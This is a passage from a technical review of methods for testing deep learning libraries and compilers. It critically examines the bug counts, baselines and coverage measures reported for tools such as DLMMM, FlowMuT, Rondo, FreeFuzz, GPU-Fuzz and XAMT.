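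DLMMM's models also ran in 3.5 seconds on average. The paper says this is at most 35 per cent of any earlier tool's time, but that figure compares DLMMM's slowest data set, at 5.06 seconds, with Muffin's 14.46. Gandalf's models took 36.9 seconds, LEMON's 63.9 and COMET's 122.7. Model size cannot fully explain these differences, because Gandalf's models average fewer than six operators but took ten times as long as DLMMM's.

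The main result is 19 new crashes and 175 new NaN and inconsistency bugs. Developers confirmed 16 of the crashes and fixed two. Thirteen of the 19 crashes were in MindSpore, and 11 of those were memory allocation failures in different operators, such as ordinary and depthwise convolution. Some of these may share a cause. Five other crashes came from features that a library did not support.

The team counted crashes differently from NaN and inconsistency bugs. The seven runs produced 42 crashes, which two researchers reduced to 19 by reading the logs. The 175 is the sum of the seven runs' NaN and inconsistency bugs, and DLMMM removes one of these as a duplicate only if a model with the same structure has already triggered it. *Scalpel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a paper by the same lead author on testing the libraries inside self-driving software, uses a similar rule, counting identical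 models as one bug and models with different configurations separately. One fault in batch normalisation could therefore be counted dozens of times, once for each different network that triggers it. When Guo and colleagues traced Audee's 1,821 inconsistencies to their causes, they found five inconsistency bugs.

The causes the paper gives cast more doubt on the 175. The three main ones are small errors that accumulate from operator to operator, randomness, and differences in how libraries implement the same operator. Many of the random cases involved dropout, which sets randomly chosen numbers to zero during training. Two correct libraries will choose different numbers, so their outputs should differ. Muffin leaves out random layers for this reason.

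To reduce false alarms, DLMMM attributes an inconsistency to a library only if its outputs differ from those of both other libraries by more than 0.15. For example, if MindSpore differs from TensorFlow by 0.40 and from PyTorch by 0.41, while TensorFlow and PyTorch differ by 0.02, DLMMM attributes the inconsistency to MindSpore. But this rule does not make the random outputs of dropout comparable, and large outputs can easily differ by more than 0.15.

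The paper mentions no developer review of the 175. It describes reporting the crashes to the libraries' communities, but not the rest. Zou and colleagues explain that inconsistencies are difficult to confirm because they show only in the final output, so developers have trouble tracing them to a part of the model. That is a fair reason for a low confirmation rate, but the 175 is still a count of models with inconsistent outputs, not of known faults. Mu and colleagues had found that developers ignored most of the defects that earlier mutation tools reported.

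### Seven runs against one

Another problem with the comparison is that each earlier tool seems to have had six hours and DLMMM 42. The main results list 19 bugs in total for COMET and 47 for Gandalf, exactly the numbers from the six-hour runs in the preliminary study. DLMMM's run on random inputs is the closest match for those runs.

| Tool | Models run | Crashes | NaN and inconsistency bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
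| DLMMM, all seven runs | 43,243 | 19 | 175 |
| DLMMM, random inputs only | 4,785 | 13 | 39 |
| Gandalf | 585 | 11 | 36 |
| COMET | 176 | 13 | 6 |
| LEMON | 338 | 1 | 0 |
| Muffin | 1,494 | 0 | 0 |

When the tools run for the same time, DLMMM's lead over Gandalf shrinks from 194 against 47 to 52 against 47, and COMET finds as many crashes as DLMMM. About 1 per cent of DLMMM's models led to a new bug, compared with 8 per cent of Gandalf's. New bugs become scarcer as a run goes on, which lowers the rate for a tool that runs thousands of models. Even so, DLMMM's total seems to come from running many models quickly rather than from models that are individually better at exposing failures.

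Nobody outside the team appears to have repeated the comparison. *Grounding Deep Learning Framework Testing in Data Flow*, which shares several authors with the DLMMM paper, uses LEMON, COMET and DevMuT as baselines, but not DLMMM.

### Separating the score from the speed

The team also ran four reduced versions of DLMMM for six hours each on random inputs. Three guided the search with a single measure, and the fourth used no guidance. The paper compares their results with the 19 crashes and 175 other bugs that the full version found across all seven of its runs, but the fair comparison is again with the full version's run on random inputs.

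| Version | Crashes | NaN and inconsistency bugs |
|---|---|---|
| All three measures | 13 | 39 |
| Bug-detection score only | 1 | 8 |
| Variety only | 5 | 2 |
| Speed only | 1 | 3 |
| No guidance | 0 | 1 |

Even after this correction, the full version found far more than any of the others. All five versions build their models the same way from the same kind of small seed model, so they probably all ran quickly. If so, speed alone is not enough to find bugs, and the combined score helped. But the paper doesn't report how many models each reduced version ran or how long they took, so readers can't tell how much of the gap comes from better models and how much from more of them. A version that kept the bug-detection score and variety but dropped running time would have tested this directly.

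Two features of the method could also widen the gap without exposing more faults. First, guidance towards variety produces models with many different structures, and DLMMM counts bugs by structure. Second, if inserting dropout makes the libraries' outputs differ, the model's fitness may rise, which would make DLMMM more likely to insert dropout again and produce more false alarms.

The result for variety is also hard to reconcile with the printed fitness formula. If variety makes up nearly all of the score, the full version should have performed much like the version guided by variety alone, but the full version found 52 bugs and the other found seven. Either the code normalises the values after all, or results vary greatly between runs. The paper gives one result per version, so the size of that variation is unknown.

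Scalpel offers some evidence that a search can benefit from one measure without the other two. It generates models for PaddleInference, the library that runs networks in the Apollo self-driving system, by combining and mutating parts of existing networks. It guides this search only by a bug-detection score like DLMMM's first measure, not by variety or running time. In six hours it found 16 crashes and 22 NaN and inconsistency bugs, while a version that chose at random found five crashes and two of the others. These are also single runs, and Zou and colleagues count inconsistencies in much the same way, but the guided version found more than three times as many crashes.

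## 2026: Mutating the data that flows through a model

DLMMM counts the ways operators connect but ignores the tensors that pass between them. In October 2026, *Grounding Deep Learning Framework Testing in Data Flow* presented FlowMuT, a tool that runs a model, records its tensors, and uses the record to decide what to change.

### The same operators with different memory

The paper's main example is attention, the operation that language models use to combine information from different words. Each word has three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. Attention compares one word's query with the keys of other words, turns the matches into weights, and uses the weights to average the words' values. A model runs several copies of this operation in parallel, called heads, and some models use the same keys and values for several heads.

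Suppose two attention heads both have the keys (1, 2). A library can store two copies, as 1, 2, 1, 2, or store 1, 2 once and read it twice, as PyTorch's expand operation does. The tensor has two rows of (1, 2) either way, so attention should give the same answer. In the FlowMuT example, separate copies gave the expected result, but tensors that shared memory exposed a bug, even though the operators and their connections were identical. COMET's diversity score would treat the two cases as the same layer input, because the data type, number of dimensions and shape match.

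Sharing memory is risky because some operations work in place, overwriting a tensor instead of creating a new one. If two rows both hold (1, 2) and such an operation doubles the first, the result is (2, 4) and (1, 2) when the rows are separate copies, but (2, 4) twice when they share memory. A compiler that rearranges operations has to distinguish these cases. Li and colleagues found that mishandled in-place operations caused 25 of their 116 torch.compile bugs, more than any other sub-type. In 17 of the 25, the compiler had failed to identify, or had wrongly identified, which tensors shared memory. *TensorBound* (2026) describes a PyTorch case in which an optimisation switched to an in-place update without checking whether the source and destination shared memory. The repair added that check.

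### The Tensor Flow Graph

FlowMuT stores its record of a model in a Tensor Flow Graph, TFG = (G, F, R). G contains the operators and the tensors that connect them. F contains what FlowMuT recorded about each tensor when it ran the model: its values, shape, data type, device, memory layout, any shared memory, and whether training needs its gradient. R contains each operator's input requirements, which the team took from the libraries' documentation and source code.

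In the small network for cats, dogs and horses, G has one tensor running from the convolution to the reshaping step and another from there to the dense layer. F records that the first tensor holds 72 numbers in four dimensions and the second holds the same 72 in two. Reshaping in PyTorch usually returns a view, which uses the same memory with a different shape, so F also records that the two tensors share memory. R records that the dense layer needs 72 numbers per picture.

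A mutation rule could insert a copy after the reshaping step. The shapes and values would stay the same, but the tensor that reaches the dense layer would have its own memory. LEMON could also insert a layer that preserves the shape, but it doesn't track memory, so it can't target this change.

### Replacing part of the graph

Each FlowMuT rule has a pattern to find in the graph, a replacement for the part that matches, and constraints on when the replacement is legal. For example, one rule makes two attention heads share memory by slicing off the first head and expanding it to fill both places. This preserves the values if both heads are (1, 2), but if the second is (3, 4), the rule would overwrite it with (1, 2), so FlowMuT has to reject the replacement. FlowMuT can check this only for the inputs it has run, since two heads may be equal on one input and different on another.

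There are three types of constraint. Input constraints apply to tensors that enter the replaced part, internal constraints to the operators and tensors inside it, and output constraints to tensors that leave it. To test the constraints, the team inspected 1,000 possible mutations by hand and judged 864 legal and 136 illegal.

| Constraints in use | Mutations kept | Legal share of those kept | Illegal mutations kept |
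|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 86.4% | 136 |
| All except input | 927 | 92.3% | 71 |
| All except output | 916 | 93.3% | 61 |
| All except internal | 907 | 94.2% | 53 |
| All three types | 880 | 96.7% | 29 |

The full set rejected only 13 legal mutations, but 29 of the 136 illegal ones (21.3 per cent) still passed. FlowMuT takes about 10.6 seconds per test, so a 12-hour run has roughly 4,000 tests. About 130 of them would be illegal at this rate, and someone would have to tell their failures apart from real bugs.

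The 96.7 per cent is not comparable with DevMuT's 81.17 per cent. FlowMuT counts a mutant as legal if it meets the rule's conditions and the operators' documented requirements, whereas DevMuT also requires it to resemble a developer's edit.

*XLA from the Trenches* (Cano, Saadat and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google's engineers test XLA, the compiler for Google's own AI chips. Their first generator built programs from scratch because randomly mutating existing graphs often made them invalid. Illegal tests remained a problem even when AI agents wrote the test generators. For example, a generator might start a sum from a number other than zero, which can make the compiler and the reference disagree when neither is wrong. When the agents detect such a case, they restrict the generator instead of reporting a bug. The whole system has led to fixes for more than 142 compiler bugs, but that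 total includes bugs found with operations from Google's real workloads.

### Where the 147 rules come from

The team collected 155 rules from 19 earlier studies. It dropped five that did not fit the Tensor Flow Graph and merged 30 duplicates, which left 120. It then listed four things a rule can change and four ways to change them: update, insert, delete and rewire. The useful combinations gave 48 rules, 21 of which were already among the 120.

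| What the rule changes | From earlier studies | New | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tensor | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| An operator | 41 | 2 | 43 |
| A connection between operators | 44 | 12 | 56 |
| A group of connected operators | 29 | 7 | 36 |
| All | 120 | 27 | 147 |

The second method produced rules such as inserting a copy to end memory sharing or changing a tensor for only one of the operators that receive it. Nearly half of the new rules concern connections, and earlier studies had rarely done more to connections than update them.

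### Five numbers for each possible mutation

FlowMuT considers every rule at every tensor, so a network with 500 tensors has 73,500 possible mutations before the constraints remove any. It describes each remaining one with five numbers. Three of them measure how unfamiliar the mutation is: one for the surrounding operators and tensors, one for the state of the tensor, and one for the rule. All three use the formula

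d(B) = (1/|B|) × Σ 1/√(1 + n(b)).

B is a set of descriptive elements, |B| is the number of elements, and n(b) is the number of mutations tried so far that contained element b. Suppose the tensor's state has these six elements:

| Element | Earlier mutations with it | 1/√(1 + n) |
|---|---|---|
| Four dimensions | 99 | 0.1 |
| float32 | 99 | 0.1 |
| Stored on the GPU | 99 | 0.1 |
| Gradient needed | 24 | 0.2 |
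| Expanded layout | 3 | 0.5 |
| Very large values | 0 | 1.0 |

The contributions add up to 2.0, so the score is 2.0/6, or 0.33. If FlowMuT tries this mutation, every count rises by one, and a second mutation with the same elements scores 0.27.

Like COMET's input formula, this one does not raise the score for a new combination of elements already seen. The paper's list of properties for this score also omits shared memory, although F records it. The layout shows memory sharing in some cases, such as expanded tensors, but the reshaped tensor in the small network has an ordinary layout and still shares memory with another tensor.

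The other two numbers estimate how much a mutation matters. Downstream impact is the share of the model's operators that come after the replaced part. In the four-operator network, it is 0.75 for a change to the convolution and 0.25 for a change to the dense layer. Gradient influence measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how strongly the model's output responds to small changes in the tensor.

### Choosing with LinUCB

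FlowMuT passes the five numbers to LinUCB, a method that *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010) introduced for choosing which news article to show a reader. It gives each option the score

θᵀx + α√(xᵀA⁻¹x),

where x is the list of numbers that describe the option. The first term is the predicted reward, with weights θ learned from earlier choices. The second is a bonus for uncertainty. The matrix A grows after every choice, so the bonus shrinks for options that resemble ones already tried, and α sets the size of the bonus.

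Suppose each option is described by two numbers, and LinUCB has chosen options described by (1, 0) three times, receiving a reward of 0.3 each time. Its early estimates are conservative, so it predicts 0.225 for the next such option and adds a bonus of 0.5α. An untried option described by (0, 1) has a prediction of zero and a bonus of α. LinUCB therefore chooses the untried option if α is 1 (1 against 0.725) and the familiar one if α is 0.2 (0.325 against 0.2).

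The descriptions matter because the list of possible mutations changes whenever the model does. If a method only recorded results for individual mutations, a result would be of little use once its mutation was no longer available. LinUCB can apply that result to other mutations described by similar numbers.

The reward is calculated from a log of the library's internal actions, such as choosing an implementation, computing a gradient or handling shared memory. It is the average of two fractions, the share of actions in the latest run that are new and the share of transitions from one action to the next that are new. If two of ten actions and four of 16 transitions are new, the reward is (0.2 + 0.25)/2, or 0.225.

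A test that crashes before completing its run gets no reward, which avoids steering the search toward repeated crashes. If a mutant runs without exposing a bug, it becomes the next seed model. Otherwise FlowMuT returns to the previous seed so that a known bug doesn't reappear in every later mutant.

### Twelve hours per network

The team compared FlowMuT with LEMON, COMET and DevMuT on 14 recent networks for ten tasks. The networks include the object detector YOLOv10-S and Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with 494 million weights. The team gave each tool 12 hours per network on PyTorch 2.12.1 and another 12 on MindSpore 2.7.1, a total of 336 hours per tool.

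| Tool | Bugs found | Hours per bug |
|---|---|---|
| LEMON | 12 | 28.0 |
| COMET | 23 | 14.6 |
| DevMuT | 28 | 12.0 |
| FlowMuT | 79 | 4.3 |

The test oracle checks for crashes, results that contradict the documentation and, as in NeuRI, disagreement between the uncompiled and compiled runs of a model in one library. Comparing runs within one library avoids the conversion problems that affected earlier comparisons between libraries.

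FlowMuT's lead is too large to dismiss, but the comparison probably understates DevMuT. DevMuT tested each model for about 45 minutes in its own evaluation, but took only about four seconds per mutant in FlowMuT's timing measurements, which is too short for long training. If the 12-hour runs used the same settings, its 28 bugs came from a much quicker version of the tool. Each tool also ran only once per network and library, so the results don't show how much the bug counts vary by chance.

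FlowMuT found 79 bugs, including 55 that none of the three other tools found and that were not on the libraries' lists of known issues. The team reported these 55.

| | PyTorch | MindSpore | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 14 | 41 | 55 |
| Confirmed | 8 | 33 | 41 |
| Fixed | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Crashes | 0 | 31 | 31 |
| Wrong or invalid numbers | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| Other silent errors | 2 | 4 | 6 |

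The two libraries had very different bugs. MindSpore's crashes came mainly from calls that worked when run operator by operator, or that the documentation allowed, but failed in another mode or on the CPU. Some had simple causes, such as a missing registration for a tensor function. Its developers confirmed 80 per cent of the MindSpore reports but had fixed none. The PyTorch reports all concerned silent errors. PyTorch's developers confirmed eight of them (57 per cent) and fixed seven.

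In one PyTorch bug, the compiled version of acosh, the inverse hyperbolic cosine, returned infinity for ordinary inputs. The textbook formula is ln(x + √(x² − 1)). When x is 10²⁰, the answer is about 46.7, but x² is 10⁴⁰, which is too large for float32. Compiled code that applies the formula directly would therefore return infinity, which may be what happened. Li and colleagues had also reported that torch.compile used numerically unstable code for acosh.

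In another of the silent errors, MindSpore's compiled max and min functions left out the positions of the values they found. One MindSpore crash led the researchers to two flaws that an attacker could use to disrupt a service, and MindSpore's security team acknowledged both.

The paper groups the reports by symptom and does not count how many depended on shared memory or layout. None of the bugs it describes from the 12-hour runs clearly depended on either. The attention example proves that such bugs exist, but the 79 bugs do not show how much of FlowMuT's success comes from looking for them.

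### More library code per test

The team measured code coverage and speed in separate runs of 250 mutations, with ten runs for each network and library.

| Tool | C++ lines | Python statements | Public functions | Seconds per test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEMON | 34.8% | 27.8% | 28.0% | 4.0 |
| COMET | 35.0% | 28.0% | 28.1% | 11.4 |
| DevMuT | 41.5% | 30.8% | 32.0% | 5.2 |
| FlowMuT | 48.1% | 37.8% | 42.2% | 10.6 |

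FlowMuT covered 6.6 percentage points more of the C++ code than DevMuT, but it took about twice as long. DevMuT could have run about 500 mutations in the time FlowMuT needed for 250, and the paper does not show how much those extra mutations would have narrowed the gap. The bug comparison does not have this problem, since every tool ran for the same number of hours.

### What the guidance contributes

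To test LinUCB, the team replaced it with other ways of choosing among the same kinds of mutation, including UCB1 and fixed priority. UCB1 is similar to LinUCB but doesn't use the five descriptive numbers. Fixed priority always follows the same order of preference.

| Selection method | Data-flow signatures | C++ lines | Public functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinUCB | 486.5 | 48.1% | 42.2% |
| Random choice | 481.2 | 33.3% | 22.7% |
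| UCB1 | 440.0 | 32.2% | 20.3% |
| Fixed priority | 115.9 | 28.4% | 17.2% |

A data-flow signature is a combination of the two operators that a tensor connects, the library code that handled it, its rough range of values, and properties such as shape, layout and shared memory. FlowMuT was designed to increase the variety of these signatures, but LinUCB found only 1.1 per cent more of them than random choice did. With random choice, FlowMuT had 42 per cent more data-flow diversity than COMET, and LinUCB raised the lead to 43.4 per cent. Almost all of the variety therefore comes from other parts of the tool, most likely the new rules, because with only the 120 older rules FlowMuT scored slightly below COMET.

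The results for code coverage are the reverse. With random choice, FlowMuT covered less C++ code than any of the three older tools, but LinUCB raised its coverage by 14.8 points, which put it above all three. This makes sense because the algorithm is rewarded for new actions inside the library, which favours mutations that run new code. By contrast, guided selection in COMET added only about 1.1 points of branch coverage.

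But some of the coverage figures are hard to reconcile. One reduced version of FlowMuT, with 38 rules, covered only 8.6 per cent of C++ lines. All versions start from the same 14 networks, so if the team measured them in the same way, the unmutated networks can hardly cover more than that. LEMON's mutations would then have added about 26 percentage points of line coverage, although they added only half a point of branch coverage in COMET's experiments on TensorFlow. The paper does not give the unmutated networks' coverage, which would help to explain the difference.

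LinUCB's small lead in signatures also depends on all five numbers. When the team removed any one, the tool found fewer signatures than random choice did. Without downstream impact, the count fell to 352.7. Removing the tensor-state number reduced code coverage the most, to 37.7 per cent of C++ lines.

These experiments don't show whether LinUCB's extra coverage led to more bugs, because their results don't include the number of bugs each selection method found. The comparison of the four tools gives only weak evidence that higher coverage goes with more bugs. Ranking the tools by C++ coverage gives the same order as ranking them by bugs found, whereas COMET had higher data-flow diversity than DevMuT but found fewer bugs. However, COMET found nearly twice as many bugs as LEMON with almost equal coverage.

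### Why COMET's score fell from 69.7 to 3.37 per cent

COMET covered 69.7 per cent of layer inputs in its own evaluation, but 3.37 per cent in the FlowMuT comparison. FlowMuT did best of the four tools in that comparison, with 5.95 per cent. The two papers use the same name for different measures, so their figures can't be compared directly.

*COMET* counted 766 possible inputs for 59 Keras layers and combined everything it covered in six hours, starting from ten networks. *FlowMuT* tested PyTorch and MindSpore. It calculated a separate share for each type of operator, averaged these shares within each run of 250 mutations on one network, and then averaged the runs.

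Both changes can lower the score sharply. Suppose there are 500 types of operator and a run covers half of the possible inputs for 30 of them. The average is 50 per cent over those 30 but only 3 per cent over all 500. If ten such runs each used a different 30 operators, together they would cover 30 per cent, but the average per run would still be 3 per cent. The paper does not report how many operators or inputs its measure includes, so readers cannot convert one score into the other.

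FlowMuT covered an average of 486.5 signatures per run, for a score of 0.046 per cent on one of the new measures, which implies about 1.06 million possible signatures. COMET's score works out at about 339 signatures, so FlowMuT's 43.4 per cent lead amounts to about 147 more per run. Both tools left more than 99.9 per cent of the possible signatures uncovered, though many of those may be combinations that no real model would produce.

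Similar figures can also mislead. COMET covered 34.9 per cent of lines in its own evaluation and 35.0 per cent of C++ lines in the new one, but the first figure is for selected TensorFlow modules and the second is for PyTorch and MindSpore. In *Stateful Testing for Deep Learning Compilers*, Ge, Qian and colleagues (2026) say that the absolute values of their diversity measures depend on the chosen set of possibilities, and they use the measures mainly to compare tools within one experiment.

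### Mutating the order of calls

Ge was also the lead author of the FlowMuT paper. The newer paper presents Rondo, a tool that leaves the model unchanged and mutates the sequence of calls to it, whereas FlowMuT mutates the model itself. Compilers such as torch.compile store compiled code and reuse it if certain conditions, called guards, still hold. If a guard is wrong, the compiler can run old code that no longer applies.

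In one PyTorch bug, a program called a function that added 6 and 3 and got 9. It then called a function with the same structure that multiplied 6 and 3, but PyTorch ran the stored addition code and returned 9 instead of 18. Testing each function separately would not have exposed the bug. Li and colleagues noted that existing compiler-testing tools mostly compile each model only once.

Rondo has 13 mutation rules for call sequences. They can change a tensor's shape or data type, update a weight, switch between training and inference, or repeat an earlier call. Rondo runs each sequence without compilation, with compilation but with the compiler's stored information cleared before every call, and with compilation and that information kept throughout. When a call fails, Rondo clears only the stored information and repeats the call with the same inputs and weights. If the result is then correct,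 information stored during earlier calls caused the error.

Ge and colleagues found 117 bugs in PyTorch, TensorFlow, JAX and MindSpore. Of these, 35 depended on information stored by earlier calls, including 22 in PyTorch. They reported 39 of the 117 bugs, and developers confirmed 35 and fixed 18.

Rondo's guidance favours sequences that make the compiler behave in rarely seen ways. Without it, the share of input configurations that the tests covered fell from 35.6 to 19.8 per cent, but coverage of the compiler's Python code fell only from 14.94 to 14.79 per cent. FlowMuT's guidance, by contrast, greatly increased code coverage but only slightly increased the variety of tensors. Ge and colleagues did not count bugs in this experiment either.

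## 2022 to 2026: Do generated models find bugs that other tests miss?

FlowMuT found nearly three times as many bugs as the next best tool in its comparison, but all four tools test libraries with whole networks. The result doesn't show whether whole networks are necessary, because tests that take less compute might have found the same bugs. Papers on these tools often conflate four comparisons that address different questions.

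| Generated models compared with | What a good result shows | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Their own seed models | Mutation exposes more than the original networks do | LEMON's mutants did so in 46 of 60 cases |
| Other generators | One generator does better under the conditions of the experiment | Most evaluations are of this kind |
| The library's own tests | The developers' tests leave a gap that models fill | Almost none |
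| Bugs that users have already reported | The tool can find faults that people run into | One benchmark, which includes no model-level tool |

Most papers also count new bugs in released versions of a library. Either the developers' tests missed these bugs before the release, or the developers knew of them and released the library anyway. A single function call with the right arguments might still have exposed them.

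### What the libraries' own tests reach

No published study appears to compare mutated models with the tested library's full test suite, or to report how much of PyTorch's or TensorFlow's code that library's own tests execute. Keras's test cases had caught none of the 12 bugs that CRADLE found, but CRADLE used published networks without mutating them.

The closest measurement is in *Free Lunch for Testing*. The team used its tool, FreeFuzz, to record the calls made by 1,493 official PyTorch tests and 1,420 official TensorFlow tests and replay each one separately. It did the same with about 500 documentation examples and 100 models per library.

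| Source of the calls | PyTorch functions | PyTorch C/C++ lines | TensorFlow functions | TensorFlow C/C++ lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 427 | 39,272 | 486 | 33,906 |
| Developers' tests | 176 | 30,476 | 216 | 31,293 |
| Models | 145 | 26,292 | 269 | 34,790 |
| All three | 470 | 42,425 | 688 | 39,575 |

Calls from models ran less of PyTorch's code than calls from the developers' tests, but more of TensorFlow's. The three sources mostly ran the same lines, but each also ran some that the others missed. The row for developers' tests almost certainly understates the full suites' coverage. FreeFuzz records only calls to documented Python functions, so it ignores direct tests of internal code, and replaying calls one by one loses whatever a test does by combining them.

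Replaying the recorded calls unchanged was enough to expose seven of FreeFuzz's 49 bugs. The arguments came from existing documentation, tests and models, and FreeFuzz supplied a better test oracle. It runs each call on the CPU, on the GPU with Nvidia's cuDNN, and on the GPU without it, then compares the results. It also reports a performance bug if a call does not run faster with a less precise data type. For example, one PyTorch convolution took 0.377 seconds with float16 and 0.101 seconds with float32.

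*A Tale of Two DL Cities* (2024) describes OPERA, which turns library tests into single-operator models and runs them on deep learning compilers. The paper compares OPERA's results with those of NNSmith and COMET, which generate models. Because developers wrote the tests for the libraries rather than the compilers, the comparison can't show which bugs a library's own tests miss.

There is also little evidence that maintainers routinely use generated models. MindSpore's community has adopted DevMuT, and Google's engineers generate programs to test their XLA compiler. The team behind ModelMeta, a 2025 tool described below, reports that industry partners use it in daily work and think highly of it, but gives no figures. Adoption suggests these tools are useful, but it doesn't show which bugs ordinary tests would have caught anyway.

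### One call at a time

The main alternative to testing with whole models is testing single functions. FreeFuzz does this by recording the arguments of function calls and then altering them: it changes a data type, chooses a random value or borrows a value from a similar function. For instance, it took the padding setting "reflect" from PyTorch's two-dimensional convolution and tried it in the three-dimensional one. The call crashed, although the documentation allows this setting.

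FreeFuzz covered more code than LEMON, ran faster and called a much wider range of functions. On TensorFlow 1.14, it called 313 functions in seven hours, while LEMON called 35 in 25 hours. LEMON's seed models already called 30 of those 35, so its mutations added only five. The mutations also added 277 lines of code to the 29,489 that the seed models had run, an increase of less than 1 per cent. The team repeated the comparison five times with almost the same results.

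The comparison of bugs is less fair because it partly measures which libraries LEMON and CRADLE support. According to the paper, the two tools could detect only one of FreeFuzz's 49 bugs. But 28 of the 49 were in PyTorch, which neither tool could run, and the other 21 were in TensorFlow 2.4, while both tools supported only the first generation of TensorFlow. The paper also doesn't report how many of LEMON's 24 bugs FreeFuzz could have found.

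### Old bugs as a benchmark

Another weakness of counting new bugs is that nobody knows how many a tool has missed. To address this, Shiri Harzevili, Pham and Wang (2023) collected 627 known bugs, 393 in PyTorch and 234 in TensorFlow, for *Benchmarking Deep Learning Fuzzers*. They installed the affected releases and ran three tools that test single functions: FreeFuzz, its extension DeepRel, and DocTer, which extracts rules about valid arguments from documentation.

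Only 257 of the bugs were in functions that the tools' databases included. FreeFuzz found ten of these, DeepRel eight and DocTer four. The paper concludes that the tools found 22 bugs and missed 235, but 22 is the sum of the three results, so a bug that two tools found would be counted twice. Some of the misses are also weak evidence about the methods, because DeepRel's results list no tests for PyTorch 1.11.0, the release with 50 of the 176 PyTorch bugs applicable to DeepRel.

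The team's analysis of the missed bugs is more useful here, because it shows how often they were missed because the tools test only single calls. FreeFuzz and DeepRel, which alter arguments in the same way, missed bugs for the following reasons.

| Why FreeFuzz and DeepRel missed the bug | Cases |
|---|---|
| They could have produced the input but did not | 74 |
| They had no suitable check for wrong results, slowness or memory use | 57 |
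| They did not try the necessary boundary value or unusual input | 23 |
| The bug needed several calls together | 23 |
| The bug needed a more complex context, such as compilation | 7 |
| Other reasons | 15 |

Bugs that needed several calls or a special context make up 30 of the 199 cases, or 15 per cent. In one, PyTorch's padding function accepts the value False when a program calls it normally but fails when the same call is inside a module that PyTorch compiles. Whole models might trigger bugs like these, but the study did not run any tools that build them. The share could be higher among library bugs in general, because the team selected bugs that it could tie to a particular function and its arguments.

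Weak checks and unlucky or missing inputs account for most of the other misses, and testers can improve both without building a model. FreeFuzz and DeepRel tried whole numbers no larger than 1,024 when altering an argument, so they could not find a TensorFlow crash that needed a number above 10¹⁸. When Shiri Harzevili and colleagues added a simple generator of boundary values and data types, FreeFuzz and DeepRel each found 12 more of the known bugs, and DocTer found 14 more. This more than doubled every tool's total, but the team designed the generator after seeing which bugs the tools had missed.

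Orion, a later tool from the same group, gives some evidence that the approach also works on new releases. In *History-Driven Fuzzing For Deep Learning Libraries*, Shiri Harzevili, Mohajer and colleagues used 376 past vulnerabilities to derive rules for generating awkward arguments, then tested later releases of PyTorch and TensorFlow. Orion reported 135 vulnerabilities, and developers confirmed 76 of them. One rule gives a function two tensors with different numbers of dimensions. This crashed TensorFlow's lower_bound, which should have rejected the input.

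### Searching one operator's settings

GPU-Fuzz takes the search for unusual arguments further by giving an operator's requirements to a solver, as NNSmith does for whole models. For a convolution, the main requirement is NNSmith's pooling formula, extended to allow for the spacing d between the filter's elements:

o = ⌊(i + 2p − d(k − 1) − 1) / s⌋ + 1.

If the input height i is 128, the padding p is 1, the filter size k is 5, and the step s and spacing d are both 1, the output height o is 126. After each solution, GPU-Fuzz picks one setting and forbids its current value, so the solver has to find a solution with a different value for that setting.

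GPU-Fuzz found a memory error in PyTorch's transposed convolution, an operator that enlarges its input. The test used a step of 200 and an input of shape (10, 40000, 2). PyTorch stored the number of elements to process as a 64-bit integer, then copied it into a 32-bit integer that was too small to hold it. The GPU code then wrote outside the memory allocated for the result. The settings are legal, but a realistic network would hardly ever use them.

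*GPU-Fuzz* reports a direct comparison with NNSmith on PyTorch. Each tool had five runs of four hours, and these are the averages.

| Per run | NNSmith | GPU-Fuzz |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 19,063 | 51,860 |
| Memory errors | 0 | 26 |
| Configuration errors | 0 | 80 |
| Inconsistencies | 293 | 0 |
| Other exceptions | 3 | 0 |

The two tools had no type of failure in common. The paper calls all of these failures bugs, but GPU-Fuzz found only 13 distinct bugs in three libraries, seven of them in PyTorch, so the counts include many repeats. Developers confirmed 12 of the 13. The tools also use different checks. GPU-Fuzz runs its tests under an Nvidia program that detects illegal memory access, and it doesn't compare numerical results, so it could not have reported an inconsistency. The paper does not mention running NNSmith's models under the same program, so some of them may have caused undetected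 memory errors.

### The same call in seven libraries

Single-call tests can also use differential testing between libraries, which had been an advantage of Keras models. XAMT, the tool in *Testing Deep Learning Library APIs via Cross-Framework Differential Fuzzing* (August 2026), matches functions that do the same job under different names. For example, PyTorch's clamp and TensorFlow's clip_by_value both limit numbers to a given range. XAMT translates the arguments, runs the functions on ordinary inputs, and keeps a group only if all its functions return matching results. This produced 676 groups with 2,563 functions from seven libraries.

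XAMT then spends a minute on each group, looking for inputs that increase disagreement. Its guidance score divides the spread of the outputs by the size of their average. Multiplying every output by 100 would raise Audee's score a hundredfold but barely change XAMT's. The inputs include infinity, NaN and numbers at the edge of a function's range.

The team reproduced 72 discrepancies, of which developers have confirmed 25 and fixed 23. Another 41 reports await a decision, including all 27 for MindSpore. In one fixed bug, TensorFlow's inverse error function returned infinity instead of about 3.83 for the largest float32 number below 1. In another, Keras's function for checking whether two numbers are close treated infinity as different from itself.

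The full version of XAMT found all 72 cases, but this is not independent evidence because its own findings define the list. It found only 50 without the unusual inputs, and 47 with random changes instead of guided ones. Code coverage reflected little of this difference, falling from 26.3 per cent to 25.6 per cent without the unusual inputs and to 24.5 per cent with random changes.

FreeFuzz rediscovered only two of these bugs, out of 15 within its scope, and DeepRel only one, out of 11. A new tool can therefore find bugs that earlier tools missed, even if its tests are no larger.

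### Errors that every version shares

Differential testing reports differences between versions, so it cannot detect an error that all of them make. For example, if a function should return 3.83 but its CPU and GPU versions both return 4, the test passes. This can happen when developers write both versions from the same mistaken formula, or when both versions call the same faulty code.

Comparing processors can miss inconsistencies that comparing libraries reveals. The XAMT team replayed 60 of the inconsistencies it had found between libraries, 50 of which could run on both a CPU and a GPU. The two processors agreed in all 50, though other inputs might have made them disagree.

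Comparing libraries can miss bugs in a similar way, because the libraries are not fully independent. For instance, XAMT ran Keras on top of TensorFlow, so a fault in TensorFlow can affect both. PyTorch and TensorFlow can both use Nvidia's cuDNN on a GPU. In 232 of its groups, XAMT compared only two libraries, so it could miss a bug that both shared.

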